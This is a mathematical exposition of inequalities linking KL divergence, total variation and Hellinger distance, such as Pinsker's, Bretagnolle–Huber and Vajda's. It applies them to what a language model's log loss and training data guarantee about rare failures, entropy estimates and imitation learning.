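The right side is slightly less than the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 0.01, the model produces such outputs at most 0.995% of the time, whereas the limit from Pinsker's inequality is 7.1%. The right side has no square root, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold also reduces the limit about a hundredfold.

The bound holds because any probability the model assigns to A is missing from the outputs that do occur. The model that emits gibberish one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of −log 0.99, which equals the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved. That divergence, about 0.01 nats, is 50 times the 0.0002 that Pinsker's inequality requires for a total variation of 0.01.

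Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, study how much data a developer needs to keep such invalid outputs below a rate ε. They observe that using Pinsker's inequality to guarantee this rate requires a log loss within about ε² of the optimum, which makes validity look harder to achieve than a low loss. With the bound above, a log loss within about ε of the optimum is enough.

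They find the same improvement in the number of training examples. If a model produces invalid outputs more than a fraction ε of the time, the chance that n samples from it are all valid is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−nε). Samples from the data are always valid, so collections of n samples from the two sources are easy to tell apart. The chance that this model fits n training examples at least as well as the true distribution does is therefore also at most e^(−nε). For a model that is only known to be at total variation ε from the data, the corresponding bound is e^(−nε²/2), which falls much more slowly as n grows.

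Suppose the developer chooses the best-fitting of a million candidate models, one of which is the true distribution. About 1,840 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen model is invalid at most 1% of the time. The same method takes about 370,000 examples to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.01. Rittler and Chaudhuri also show that the dependence on 1/ε is the best possible for a learner that must pick one of the candidates. Their example has two candidates, which are uniform distributions on intervals that overlap almost completely. With too few examples, all of them are likely to fall in the overlap, so the learner has to guess.

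These sample sizes assume that the true distribution is among the candidates. Rittler and Chaudhuri contrast this with earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues on candidates that put much of their probability on outputs that never occur in the data. Training examples then don't show whether those outputs are valid, and a learner that must pick a candidate may need exponentially many separate validity checks. The inequality Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL) still holds, but every candidate's KL divergence may be too large for it to help.

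### Failures that do occur in the data

A developer can seldom be sure that the data never contain a failure. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives a bound on the failure's true rate based on a sample. If none of n independent examples contains the failure, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a million documents without the failure, the rate could still be about three in a million.

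So let p = P(A) be small but positive, and let q = Q(A) be larger. The coin proof of Pinsker's inequality replaced x(1 − x) by its maximum of 1/4. Between p and q, however, x(1 − x) is never more than q, and using q instead gives a refinement that Seldin presents:

KL ≥ (q − p)² / (2q)

Solving for q,

q ≤ p + √(2p KL) + 2 KL

The limit is proportional to the KL divergence when p is much smaller than the divergence, because the last term dominates, but the square root dominates again when p is much larger. A failure therefore counts as rare only if p is small compared with the KL divergence, which is lower for a better model.

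Solving the equation for two coins numerically gives the exact limits, which are lower than those from Seldin's formula. For a KL divergence of 0.01 they are:

| Rate in the data | Highest possible rate in the model | Pinsker's limit |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.995% | 7.07% |
| 0.0003% | 0.998% | 7.07% |
| 0.1% | 1.35% | 7.17% |
| 1% | 3.11% | 8.07% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

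The second row is the case of a million clean documents, and its limit is almost the same as if the failure never occurred. For common events, the bound from Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight.

The relative increase in a rare failure can still be large. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of the data could be 13 times as common in the model's output, and one that occurs three times in a million could be more than 3,000 times as common. To guarantee that the model at most doubles a rare failure rate p, the KL divergence has to be below about 0.31p. For a failure that occurs once in a million documents, that is 0.00000031 nats per document. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only when the divergence is below 2p², which for the same failure is about 150,000 times smaller.

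A lower log loss also does not remove failures that are in the data. If 2% of the programs in the data have a security flaw, a model with zero KL divergence from the data writes flawed programs 2% of the time.

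## What can be said when the divergence is large

When the KL divergence is 2 nats or more, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation, √(KL/2), is at least 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is then, in Canonne's words, "totally and utterly useless". Divergences this large are common for whole documents because KL divergence grows with the length of a text.

When the KL divergence is 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality doesn't show that the total variation is below 1. The total variation must still be below 1 if the divergence is finite, because a total variation of 1 means that P and Q have no outcome in common. The model then gives zero probability to everything in the data, which makes the divergence infinite. But this argument doesn't show how far below 1 the total variation is. Neither it nor Pinsker's inequality rules out a total variation of 0.999999 when the divergence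 is 2.01 nats.

### The Bretagnolle–Huber bound

A different inequality rules this out. For any P and Q,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)))

The right side is below 1 whenever the KL divergence is finite, and at 2.01 nats it is 0.931. Bretagnolle and Huber (1979), in *Estimation des densités*, used the inequality to prove limits on how accurately anyone can estimate a probability density from n samples. They did this by finding densities that differ appreciably but that no test can reliably tell apart from n samples.

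The following proof, which Canonne adapts from a textbook by the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, compares the smaller and the larger of P(x) and Q(x) for each outcome. The smaller values sum to 1 − TV. All the values together sum to 2, so the larger ones sum to 1 + TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ√(ab))² ≤ (Σa)(Σb) for any nonnegative numbers a and b. Take a to be the smaller value and b the larger. Their product is P(x)Q(x) whichever is which, so

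(Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV²

It remains to show that the left side is at least e^(−KL). The sum inside the bracket is the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) over samples from P. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives

log Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) ≥ ½ Σ P(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)) = −½ KL(P‖Q)

Doubling both sides and taking exponentials gives (Σ√(P(x)Q(x)))² ≥ e^(−KL). So e^(−KL) ≤ 1 − TV², and rearranging this gives the bound.

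In the three-word example, e^(−KL) is 0.961, the squared sum is 0.978 and 1 − TV² is 0.990. The resulting limit on total variation is 0.198. Pinsker's limit of 0.142 is tighter because the divergence is small.

The sum Σ√(P(x)Q(x)) equals 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Cauchy–Schwarz step therefore bounds total variation in terms of Hellinger distance, and KL divergence appears only when we apply Jensen's inequality.

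The proof also covers a tester who knows that one source is more common than the other. Suppose a fraction w of samples come from P and the rest from Q. The best test's error rate, e, is then the sum of the smaller of wP(x) and (1 − w)Q(x), and the larger values sum to 1 − e. The same two steps give

e(1 − e) ≥ w(1 − w) e^(−KL)

*On f-Divergences* derives an equivalent bound in a different way. If 10% of the posts on a forum come from a model whose KL divergence is 2 nats, every classifier is wrong on at least 1.2% of posts. If half the posts come from the model, every classifier is wrong on at least 3.5%.

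### Why this bound never becomes vacuous

The second proof of Pinsker's inequality, which built a new model by reweighting Q by e^f for some score f, rested on the Donsker–Varadhan formula: KL ≥ E_P[f] − log E_Q[e^f] for every f. Canonne asked whether the Bretagnolle–Huber bound also follows from that formula, and Hao-Chung Cheng supplied a proof. The score is

f(x) = log min(1, P(x)/Q(x))

With this score, the new model is proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), which is the part that the data and the old model share. A developer who knew P could build it by discarding samples of the old model wherever Q is too high. E_Q[e^f] is the fraction of samples that survive, 1 − TV. By Jensen's inequality, E_P[f] is at least −log(1 + TV). So

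KL ≥ −log(1 − TV) − log(1 + TV) = −log(1 − TV²)

which is the same bound.

The proof of Pinsker's inequality used scores of +λ and −λ. With the best λ, they guaranteed a reduction in log loss of 2 TV², which is at most 2 nats. Cheng's score has no lower limit. When the total variation is close to 1, it discards nearly all of the model's output and multiplies the probability of the rest by 1/(1 − TV). The guaranteed reduction grows without limit as TV approaches 1, so a model with a finite KL divergence can't have a total variation of 1.

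### Weaker, sharper and best possible bounds

Since 1 − e^(−KL) is never more than KL, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is at most √KL, which is √2 times Pinsker's limit. The ratio of the two limits approaches √2 as the divergence approaches zero. The limits are equal at about 1.594 nats, where both are 0.89, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter at larger divergences.

Tsybakov's textbook gives a weaker version:

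TV ≤ 1 − ½ e^(−KL)

Squaring the right side gives 1 − e^(−KL) plus a positive term, so Tsybakov's version follows from the bound above. Canonne wonders what advantage it has, since it never goes below ½. One advantage is that it gives a lower bound on testing errors. The best test's two error rates, for mistaking P for Q and Q for P, add up to 1 − TV, so the error rates of any test add up to at least ½ e^(−KL). Bretagnolle and Huber had already printed both versions in a single line. *Fano's inequality for random variables* later improved the ½ to about 0.69, and the resulting bound is tighter than the square-root form except at small divergences.

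Igor Vajda had already published a sharper bound in 1970:

KL ≥ log((1 + TV)/(1 − TV)) − 2 TV/(1 + TV)

*On f-Divergences* reports numerical checks in which this bound is slightly tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber at every value of total variation. It also doesn't lose the factor of √2 at small divergences. It is less convenient in proofs because solving it for total variation requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of we^w.

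Vajda also asked for the best possible bound. For each value of the total variation, this is the lowest KL divergence that any pair of distributions with that total variation can have. No inequality that uses only these two quantities can be stronger. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, give an explicit formula for it, as a minimum over one parameter. A change of variables turns their formula into

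KL ≥ min over q of [(q + TV) log((q + TV)/q) + (1 − q − TV) log((1 − q − TV)/(1 − q))]

where q runs from 0 to 1 − TV. The bracket is the KL divergence between two coins whose heads probabilities are q + TV and q. The bound is valid because the coin proof of Pinsker's inequality reduces any P and Q to two such coins without increasing the divergence. Since the two coins that minimize the bracket are themselves a pair of distributions with this total variation, no stronger bound can hold.

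Fedotov, Harremoës and Topsøe had described the same curve in 2003 without a minimum. Every positive number t gives one point on it:

TV = (t/2)(1 − (coth t − 1/t)²)

KL = log(t/sinh t) + t coth t − t²/sinh² t

For example, t = 3.8 gives a total variation of 0.866 and a KL divergence of 2.004. The table compares the upper limits on total variation from all five bounds.

| KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Tsybakov | Vajda | Best possible |
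|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.505 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.548 | 0.237 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.536 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.726 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.900 | 0.865 |
| 5 | vacuous | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 |

Up to about half a nat, Pinsker's limit on total variation is within 3% of the best possible one, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated. Above 2 nats, a model that matches the data except when it emits gibberish is almost as easy to distinguish from the data as any model with the same KL divergence can be. If it emits gibberish a fraction g of the time, its KL divergence is −log(1 − g) and its total variation is g, which equals 1 − e^(−KL). No valid limit can be lower than that. At 2 nats, g is 0.8647 and the best possible limit is 0.8652, and the gap shrinks further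 as the divergence grows.

### How many tosses tell two coins apart?

At 5 nats, all the limits are very close to 1, but the differences between them matter for determining how much evidence a nearly certain answer requires.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 55% of the time. A tester tosses it n times and must then say which kind it is, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ in either case. How large must n be?

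Let P be the distribution of n tosses of the fair coin and Q that of n tosses of the biased one. The tester answers "fair" with probability at least 1 − δ under P and at most δ under Q, so the total variation is at least 1 − 2δ. For independent tosses, the KL divergence is n times the divergence of a single toss. With a bias of ε = 0.05, that is

k = ½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²)) = 0.005025

Pinsker's inequality then requires (1 − 2δ)² ≤ nk/2, or

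n ≥ 2(1 − 2δ)²/k

Bretagnolle–Huber requires (1 − 2δ)² ≤ 1 − e^(−nk). Since 1 − (1 − 2δ)² = 4δ(1 − δ), this means

n ≥ (1/k) log(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))

Canonne works through the same problem for a general bias, but one exponent has a stray factor of ½, and the simplified bound at the end, log(1/(2δ))/(2ε²), is slightly higher than the preceding line justifies. Neither error affects the conclusion that the number of tosses must grow in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε².

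The last column of the next table uses the bell-curve approximation to the number of heads to estimate how many tosses the tester really needs.

| Allowed error δ | Minimum from Pinsker | Minimum from Bretagnolle–Huber | Tosses really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 255 | 204 | about 650 |
| 1% | 383 | 643 | about 2,150 |
| 0.1% | 397 | 1,099 | about 3,800 |
| 10^(−6) | 398 | 2,474 | about 9,000 |

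The minimum number of tosses given by Pinsker's inequality never exceeds 398, however small the error demanded, because the KL divergence of 398 tosses is just over 2 nats. From there on, the inequality can't exclude a total variation of 1, which would mean a test that never makes a mistake.

Under Bretagnolle–Huber, each toss multiplies e^(−nk) by 0.995, so it lowers the smallest error the bound permits by about half a percent but never to zero. Making δ ten times smaller adds about 458 tosses to the minimum, however small δ already is. Tsybakov's version requires 2δ ≥ ½ e^(−nk), which differs from the condition above only by the factor 1 − δ, so it gives almost exactly the same numbers.

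At δ = 10^(−6), the tester actually needs 3.6 times as many tosses as the Bretagnolle–Huber minimum, and the ratio approaches about four as δ shrinks. Even the best possible inequality between KL divergence and total variation would raise the minimum only from 2,474 to about 2,610. The bound is weak because it uses only the KL divergence between the coins. Stopping the proof before Jensen's inequality and using the exact value of Σ√(P(x)Q(x)) for the two coins doubles the minimum to about 4,950.

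These minimums are necessary but may not be sufficient. After 2,474 tosses, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit on total variation is 0.999998, which allows an error as low as one in a million, but the best test's actual error is about 0.6%.

When a model's KL divergence is large, an upper bound of 0.997 on its total variation permits samples that are easy to tell from the data, but the actual total variation may be tiny. The model that never predicts cocoa has an infinite KL divergence, so every bound in this section allows a total variation of 1, but the actual value is 0.1. Showing that a model is far from its data requires a test that tells them apart.

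## What a log loss figure guarantees

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation using the KL divergence, but a developer who tests a model measures its log loss, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data. The unknown entropy and the finite number of test examples both limit what a log loss figure can guarantee about total variation.

### The limit from the loss alone

Text is discrete, so every outcome has a probability of at most 1. It follows that −log P(x) is never negative, and neither is its average, the entropy. The KL divergence is therefore at most the log loss L, and Pinsker's inequality gives

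TV(P,Q) ≤ √(L/2)

This bound doesn't require knowing the entropy, but it is weak. The three-word model has a log loss of 0.938, which limits its total variation to 0.685. Its KL divergence gave a limit of 0.142, and the actual value is 0.1. For a uniform choice among eight tokens, even a perfect model has a log loss of log 8, or about 2.08 nats. No test can tell this model from the data, but the bound is 1.02, which is vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1.

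A different argument gets more out of the same number. Since no probability exceeds 1, the product P(x)Q(x) is at most the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). Summing over all outcomes shows that the average of Q(x) under P is at most 1 − TV. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least e^(−L), so

TV(P,Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−L)

The bound 1 − e^(−L) is 1 minus the reciprocal of the perplexity, and it is smaller than √(L/2) for every positive L. No bound based on the loss alone can be tighter, because if the data always produce the same token and the model gives that token probability e^(−L), the log loss is L and the total variation is exactly 1 − e^(−L). The bound is 0.609 for the three-word model and 0.875 for the eight tokens.

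The next table compares the eight-token case with another that has the same log loss.

| Data | Model | Entropy | KL | Log loss | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform choice among eight tokens | uniform over the eight | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| always the same token | uniform over the eight | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.875 |

Both models are equally uncertain about the next token. In the first row, the model's uncertainty matches the data, so the KL divergence is zero and Pinsker's inequality correctly limits the total variation to zero. High entropy makes the loss figure less informative, but it doesn't weaken the inequality. In the second row, the model is wrong and the divergence exceeds 2 nats, so Pinsker's inequality is vacuous even if the entropy is known.

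For continuous data, the raw loss guarantees nothing. The model assigns probability densities, which can exceed 1, so entropy and log loss can be negative. Suppose a length in meters is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.01, and the model spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 0.02. The model's density is 50, so its log loss is −log 50, or −3.91. Its KL divergence is 0.69 and its total variation is 0.5. Recording the same lengths in millimeters adds 6.91 to both the entropy and the log loss, which becomes 3.00, but doesn't change the KL divergence or total variation.

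### Comparing two models

Because the entropy doesn't depend on the model, the difference in KL divergence between two models tested on the same data equals their difference in log loss. If the losses are averages per token, as in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, multiplying their difference by the number of tokens gives the difference in KL divergence. The model with the lower log loss has the lower KL divergence, but it may have the higher total variation. For example, the model that never predicts cocoa has an infinite log loss and a total variation of 0.1, while a model with Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has a log loss of 0.986 and a total variation of 0.2.

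When two models are compared on the same data, the worse one's KL divergence is also at least the difference in loss, because the better one's can't be negative. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives an example with three training runs of Delphi, a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, that differ only in their random seeds. Their average log loss is 0.446 nats per byte of text. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1 gives a combined model with a loss of 0.435. The runs' KL divergence therefore averages at least 0.011 nats per byte. The true figure may be much higher, since the combined model keeps any errors that all three runs share.

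To guarantee a small total variation, however, a developer needs an upper bound on the KL divergence, and so a lower bound on the entropy. A model's log loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. If a new model beats all others, the others had more divergence than anyone had proved, but this doesn't show how much divergence the new model has. Without further assumptions, the only lower bound on the entropy of discrete data is zero.

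Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model is fully calibrated, the average entropy of its own predictions equals its log loss. Computing that entropy therefore adds no information, and it can't be relied on as an estimate of the text's entropy. A model is fully calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Whenever it gives the next token a 70% chance of being "the", the next token is "the" 70% of the time. A model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token is fully calibrated, but its predictions have far more entropy than the text. Real models seem to be close to calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the calibration of 45 public language models, log loss fell by less than 0.34%.

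### When the data come from another model

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that KL divergence can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown probabilities P(x). They note one exception, distillation, where a developer trains a student model on text from a teacher model and can look up the teacher's probabilities. The average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over the teacher's texts then estimates the KL divergence.

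The developer doesn't need Pinsker's inequality, because the same texts and probabilities are enough to estimate total variation with the formula that Price and colleagues use. But both estimates measure the student's distance from the teacher, and the teacher may differ from human writers. If the teacher is at total variation 0.3 from human text and the student is at 0.05 from the teacher, the student is between 0.25 and 0.35 from human text.

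Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a large model as a stand-in for the true distribution in some of their experiments. For the Qwen family, for instance, they measure the KL divergence of smaller models from a 72-billion-parameter one. They report that disagreement between models reveals a larger or smaller share of the divergence depending on which reference they choose.

### Estimating the entropy of text

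For human text, researchers estimate the entropy by extrapolation. As the number of parameters N grows, log loss falls roughly along a curve of the form

L(N) = E + A N^(−η)

where A and η are positive constants. The constant E, the irreducible loss, is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. A well-known version from 2022, the Chinchilla scaling law, adds a term that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows its authors in interpreting E as the entropy of natural text.

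*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the lowest possible log loss is the average entropy of the next token given the context. The paper divides this minimum into a part that a richer context can remove and a "subjective" part that remains. Scaling up the model and its training data changes neither part.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published one of the most recent fits in November 2026. They measured the loss of 77 public language models and 98 small character-level models on web text from August 2026, which they chose because few of the models could have trained on it. Their central estimate of E is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They call the uncertainty in this estimate the most important limitation of their results.

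The next table shows how the uncertainty in E affects the upper limit on total variation for the next byte of text, averaged over positions. Pinsker's inequality also holds for these averages because the square root is concave. The first three rows use measured losses, and the last row is for a hypothetical stronger model.

| Model | Log loss per byte | Limit from the loss alone | Limit if E = 0.334 | Limit if E = 0.317 | Limit if E = 0.260 |
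|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.599 | 0.539 | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Pythia, 405 million parameters | 0.588 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.405 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters | 0.446 | 0.360 | 0.237 | 0.254 | 0.305 |
| hypothetical | 0.340 | 0.288 | 0.056 | 0.107 | 0.200 |

The better a model is, the more its guarantee depends on E. The choice of E hardly matters for the smallest model, because most of its excess loss remains whichever value is right. For the hypothetical model, the limit at one end of E's range is more than three times the limit at the other.

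Overestimating E is also worse than underestimating it, because the limit may then be false, whereas an estimate that is too low only makes the limit higher than necessary. A cautious developer would use 0.260, which still gives a lower limit than the loss alone in every row. All these limits are for single bytes. The divergence adds up over longer passages, and at the central estimate Delphi's passes 2 nats within 16 bytes.

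E is hard to estimate because it describes models far larger than any that exist. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the curve to six models from the Pythia family with and without E. Leaving E out changes the exponent η by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. It would be simpler to subtract E from the measured losses and fit a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but this requires a very accurate value of E, which researchers often can't get without fitting the whole curve first.

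Even a perfect fit might not give the entropy. If all the models in a family share some weakness that more parameters don't fix, such as too little training data, their losses level off above the entropy. E is then too high, which is dangerous because it makes the excess loss look smaller than it is. The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare a single power law for the whole excess loss with a sum of two power laws, and find that both fit current models about equally well. They would need larger models to tell which is right.

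### What n training examples guarantee

Another kind of guarantee uses the number of training examples and the number of models the developer chooses from, rather than the entropy.

Suppose there are M candidate models, one of which equals the data distribution P. The developer picks the candidate with the lowest average log loss on n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

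H² ≤ log(M/δ)/n

where H is its Hellinger distance from the data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state the bound with an extra factor of 2 because their H² is twice as large.

The proof bounds the chance that a bad candidate fits the examples at least as well as P. For any candidate Q, the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) under P is Σ√(P(x)Q(x)), which is 1 − H². Since the examples are independent, the product of these square roots over all n examples has an average of (1 − H²)^n, which is at most e^(−nH²). Q fits the examples at least as well as P only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least 1 is no greater than its average, so this happens with probability at most e^(−nH²).

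If Q's squared distance from P exceeds log(M/δ)/n, the probability that Q fits the data at least as well as P is below δ/M. There are at most M such candidates, so the probability that any of them fits at least as well as P is at most δ. The chosen model always fits at least as well as P, because P is one of the candidates. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's squared distance from P is at most log(M/δ)/n.

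To convert this into total variation, recall the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the Bretagnolle–Huber proof, (1 − H²)² ≤ 1 − TV². It implies TV² ≤ 2H² − H⁴, so TV ≤ √2 H and

TV ≤ √(2 log(M/δ)/n)

For a million candidates and 99% confidence, guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.01 takes about 370,000 examples, the same number as in the comparison with invalid outputs. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. No method can improve on this rate in general. After n tosses of a fair coin, the observed frequency of heads is typically off by about 1/(2√n), and this error equals the total variation between the estimated distribution and the true one.

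The proof also covers training that stops early. If the chosen model's average training loss is within s nats of the lowest among the candidates, the bound on H² increases by s/2. With unlimited data and s = 0.02, the total variation would be at most about 0.14, compared with 0.1 from Pinsker's inequality for a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

Real model classes are infinite because parameters can vary continuously, so Foster and colleagues replace M with a covering number. This is the size of the smallest finite set of distributions such that, for every model in the class, some member of the set gives every outcome almost as much probability as the model does, or more. For many classes with d parameters, the bound on H² is then about d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

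These counts are too crude to give a useful guarantee for a large neural network. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can take 2^(16 billion) forms, so log M is about 11 billion, and the formula requires over two trillion independent documents to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers are conservative for modern networks. The requirement that P be among the candidates is also strict, since real data may contain noise or errors that no candidate can fit.

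If P is among the candidates, however, training also gives the missing lower bound on the entropy. The lowest training loss is at most P's average loss on the same examples, which is close to the entropy when n is large. So, apart from sampling error, the KL divergence is at most the log loss on new data minus the training loss. A model with a training loss of 0.90 and a loss of 0.92 on new data would have a divergence of at most about 0.02 and a total variation of at most about 0.1. This argument fails if P is not a candidate. For example, if the only candidate is a bad model, its two losses will be about equal, but its divergence can be large.

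### A coin that shows no heads

The guarantee uses Hellinger distance, even though training minimizes log loss, because KL divergence can be infinite when a model is close to the true distribution. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with a small probability p. A developer tosses it n times and sees no heads, so the best-fitting model assigns heads probability zero. The coin's KL divergence from this model is infinite, because the coin can land heads, but the total variation distance between them is only p.

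If a coin lands heads with probability p = 0.01, the chance of seeing no heads is 37% in 100 tosses and about one in 23,000 in 1,000 tosses. When no heads appear, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives heads zero probability, and its KL divergence is infinite. The chance of this is never zero, so the average KL divergence over all possible sets of n tosses is infinite for every n, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound from it. The squared Hellinger distance H² is always finite, and is 0.005 when no heads appear.

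The total variation is small because a coin with a large p would probably have landed heads at least once. Seldin's limit of about 3/n for a failure that never appears in n examples applies here too, so after 100 tosses without heads, p is at most 0.03 with 95% confidence.

Testing the model on new tosses may not reveal the problem. With p = 0.01, another 100 tosses also have a 37% chance of showing no heads. If they show none, the measured log loss is zero, although the true log loss is infinite. Putting the measured value into TV ≤ 1 − e^(−L) would wrongly imply that the model is perfect.

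A safer calculation averages Q(x) over the new examples rather than −log Q(x). The proof of that bound showed that the true average of Q(x) is at most 1 − TV. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error because Q(x) lies between 0 and 1. It does not apply to −log Q(x), which has no upper limit. After 100 new tosses without heads, the total variation is at most 0.122 with 95% confidence. This method is of little use for long documents, because each one has a tiny probability.

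The KL route does work if the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) never exceeds some number W. An inequality in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) then implies

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (4 + 2 log W) H²

Combining this with Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √(2 + log W) × H, whereas the direct route gives √2 × H. If W is a million, the limit from the KL route is 2.8 times as high, and matching the direct limit takes 7.9 times as many examples. For whole texts, log W can grow in proportion to the length.

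According to Chen and colleagues, the factor of log W is sometimes unavoidable in bounds on the KL divergence. For models with d parameters, this factor disappears once the number of examples n is large enough, and the divergence is then of order d/n. Both routes then give a total variation of order √(d/n), but how large n must be typically also depends on log W.

A developer can enforce a cap on the likelihood ratio by smoothing the model. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* does this for predictions of a single bit. For example, mixing the model that always predicts tails with 1% of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5%. If the true probability of heads is 1%, the KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.0019.

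### From statistics to imitation learning

Foster and colleagues trace the classical Hellinger guarantee to a 1995 paper by Wing Hung Wong and Xiaotong Shen, a 2000 book by Sara van de Geer and a 2006 paper by Tong Zhang. They take the covering number from Wong and Shen, and credit Zhang with the step that turns the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) into a Hellinger distance. That average is never above 1, however large the log loss gets.

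Their own paper applies the result to imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recordings of its actions. Training a language model on text is an example, where the prompt is the situation, the tokens are the actions and the source of the text is the expert. Minimizing log loss on the actions is the same as maximum likelihood over whole recordings, because the probabilities of everything the expert doesn't control are the same for every candidate. The guarantee therefore applies to whole recordings and has no term for the number of actions in each.

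An earlier KL-based guarantee by Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues required every candidate to give each action some minimum probability. Foster and colleagues expect that any guarantee stated in KL divergence would need such a condition.

Other papers use the Hellinger bound as a standard tool. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) states it for responses to prompts, with H² averaged over the prompts. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) also use it, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) then converts it to total variation.

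The guarantee is strongest when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose each question in the training data has exactly one answer, and the model gives that answer probability q. Then 1 − H² = √q, so the total variation is 1 − q = 2H² − H⁴, which is at most 2H². This bound is proportional to H² rather than H, so it falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Rittler and Chaudhuri found the same fast rate for outputs that never occur in the data, which here include every wrong answer.

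Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks in which the situation changes randomly after each action. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and R, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R log(2M/δ)/n. When the expert's choices vary, the bound has a second term that shrinks only as 1/√n. This term is proportional to the standard deviation in reward due to the expert's own choices, and they prove that no learner can avoid it in general.

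## Small total variation with large KL divergence: noisy data and truncated log loss

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a small KL divergence means a small total variation, but the KL divergence can be infinite even when the total variation is small. Suppose the coin that showed no heads lands heads with probability ε, and the model gives heads probability zero. The total variation is then ε, and the KL divergence is infinite. Berend and colleagues note that for every positive total variation, some pair of distributions has an infinite KL divergence.

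The KL divergence can be large even when the model gives heads a positive probability. If ε is 0.01 and that probability is e^(−1000), the divergence is about 9.9 nats and the total variation is still 0.01. If the exponent is ten times larger, the divergence is about ten times larger, but the total variation stays at 0.01.

Price and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two programs, vLLM and SGLang, running the same small language model. Each program sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens, and small numerical differences changed which tokens were included. Of the 500-token samples, 29% contained a token to which one of the programs gave zero probability, so the estimated KL divergence was infinite, while the estimated total variation was 0.586. Developers also create such zeros on purpose. *LK Losses* (2026) describes small models with a reduced vocabulary, whose divergence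 from the full model is infinite for the same reason.

### When a reverse inequality holds

An upper bound on KL divergence in terms of total variation needs an extra assumption. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Sason, 2015) gives such bounds under two different assumptions.

The first assumption is that the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) never exceeds some number W. If it also never falls below b, which may be zero, then

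KL(P‖Q) ≤ (W log W/(W − 1) − b) × TV(P,Q)

For the proof, let z = P(x)/Q(x) be the likelihood ratio of an outcome x, which contributes Q(x) z log z to the divergence. Where z is above 1, this contribution equals (P(x) − Q(x)) · z log z/(z − 1). The second factor increases with z, so it is at most W log W/(W − 1). The differences P(x) − Q(x) over these outcomes add up to the total variation, so together the outcomes contribute at most TV · W log W/(W − 1). The outcomes where z is below 1 together contribute at most −b TV.

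In the three-word example, the ratios run from 0.5 to 1.2, which limits the KL divergence to 0.059, and the actual value is 0.040. For the model that emits gibberish a fraction g of the time and otherwise matches the data, the bound is exact. Even if the ratio can reach a million, the multiplier is only 13.8, so a total variation of 0.01 limits the divergence to 0.14.

The second assumption is that there are finitely many outcomes and the model gives each of them a probability of at least q_min. Then

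KL(P‖Q) ≤ log(1 + 2 TV²/q_min)

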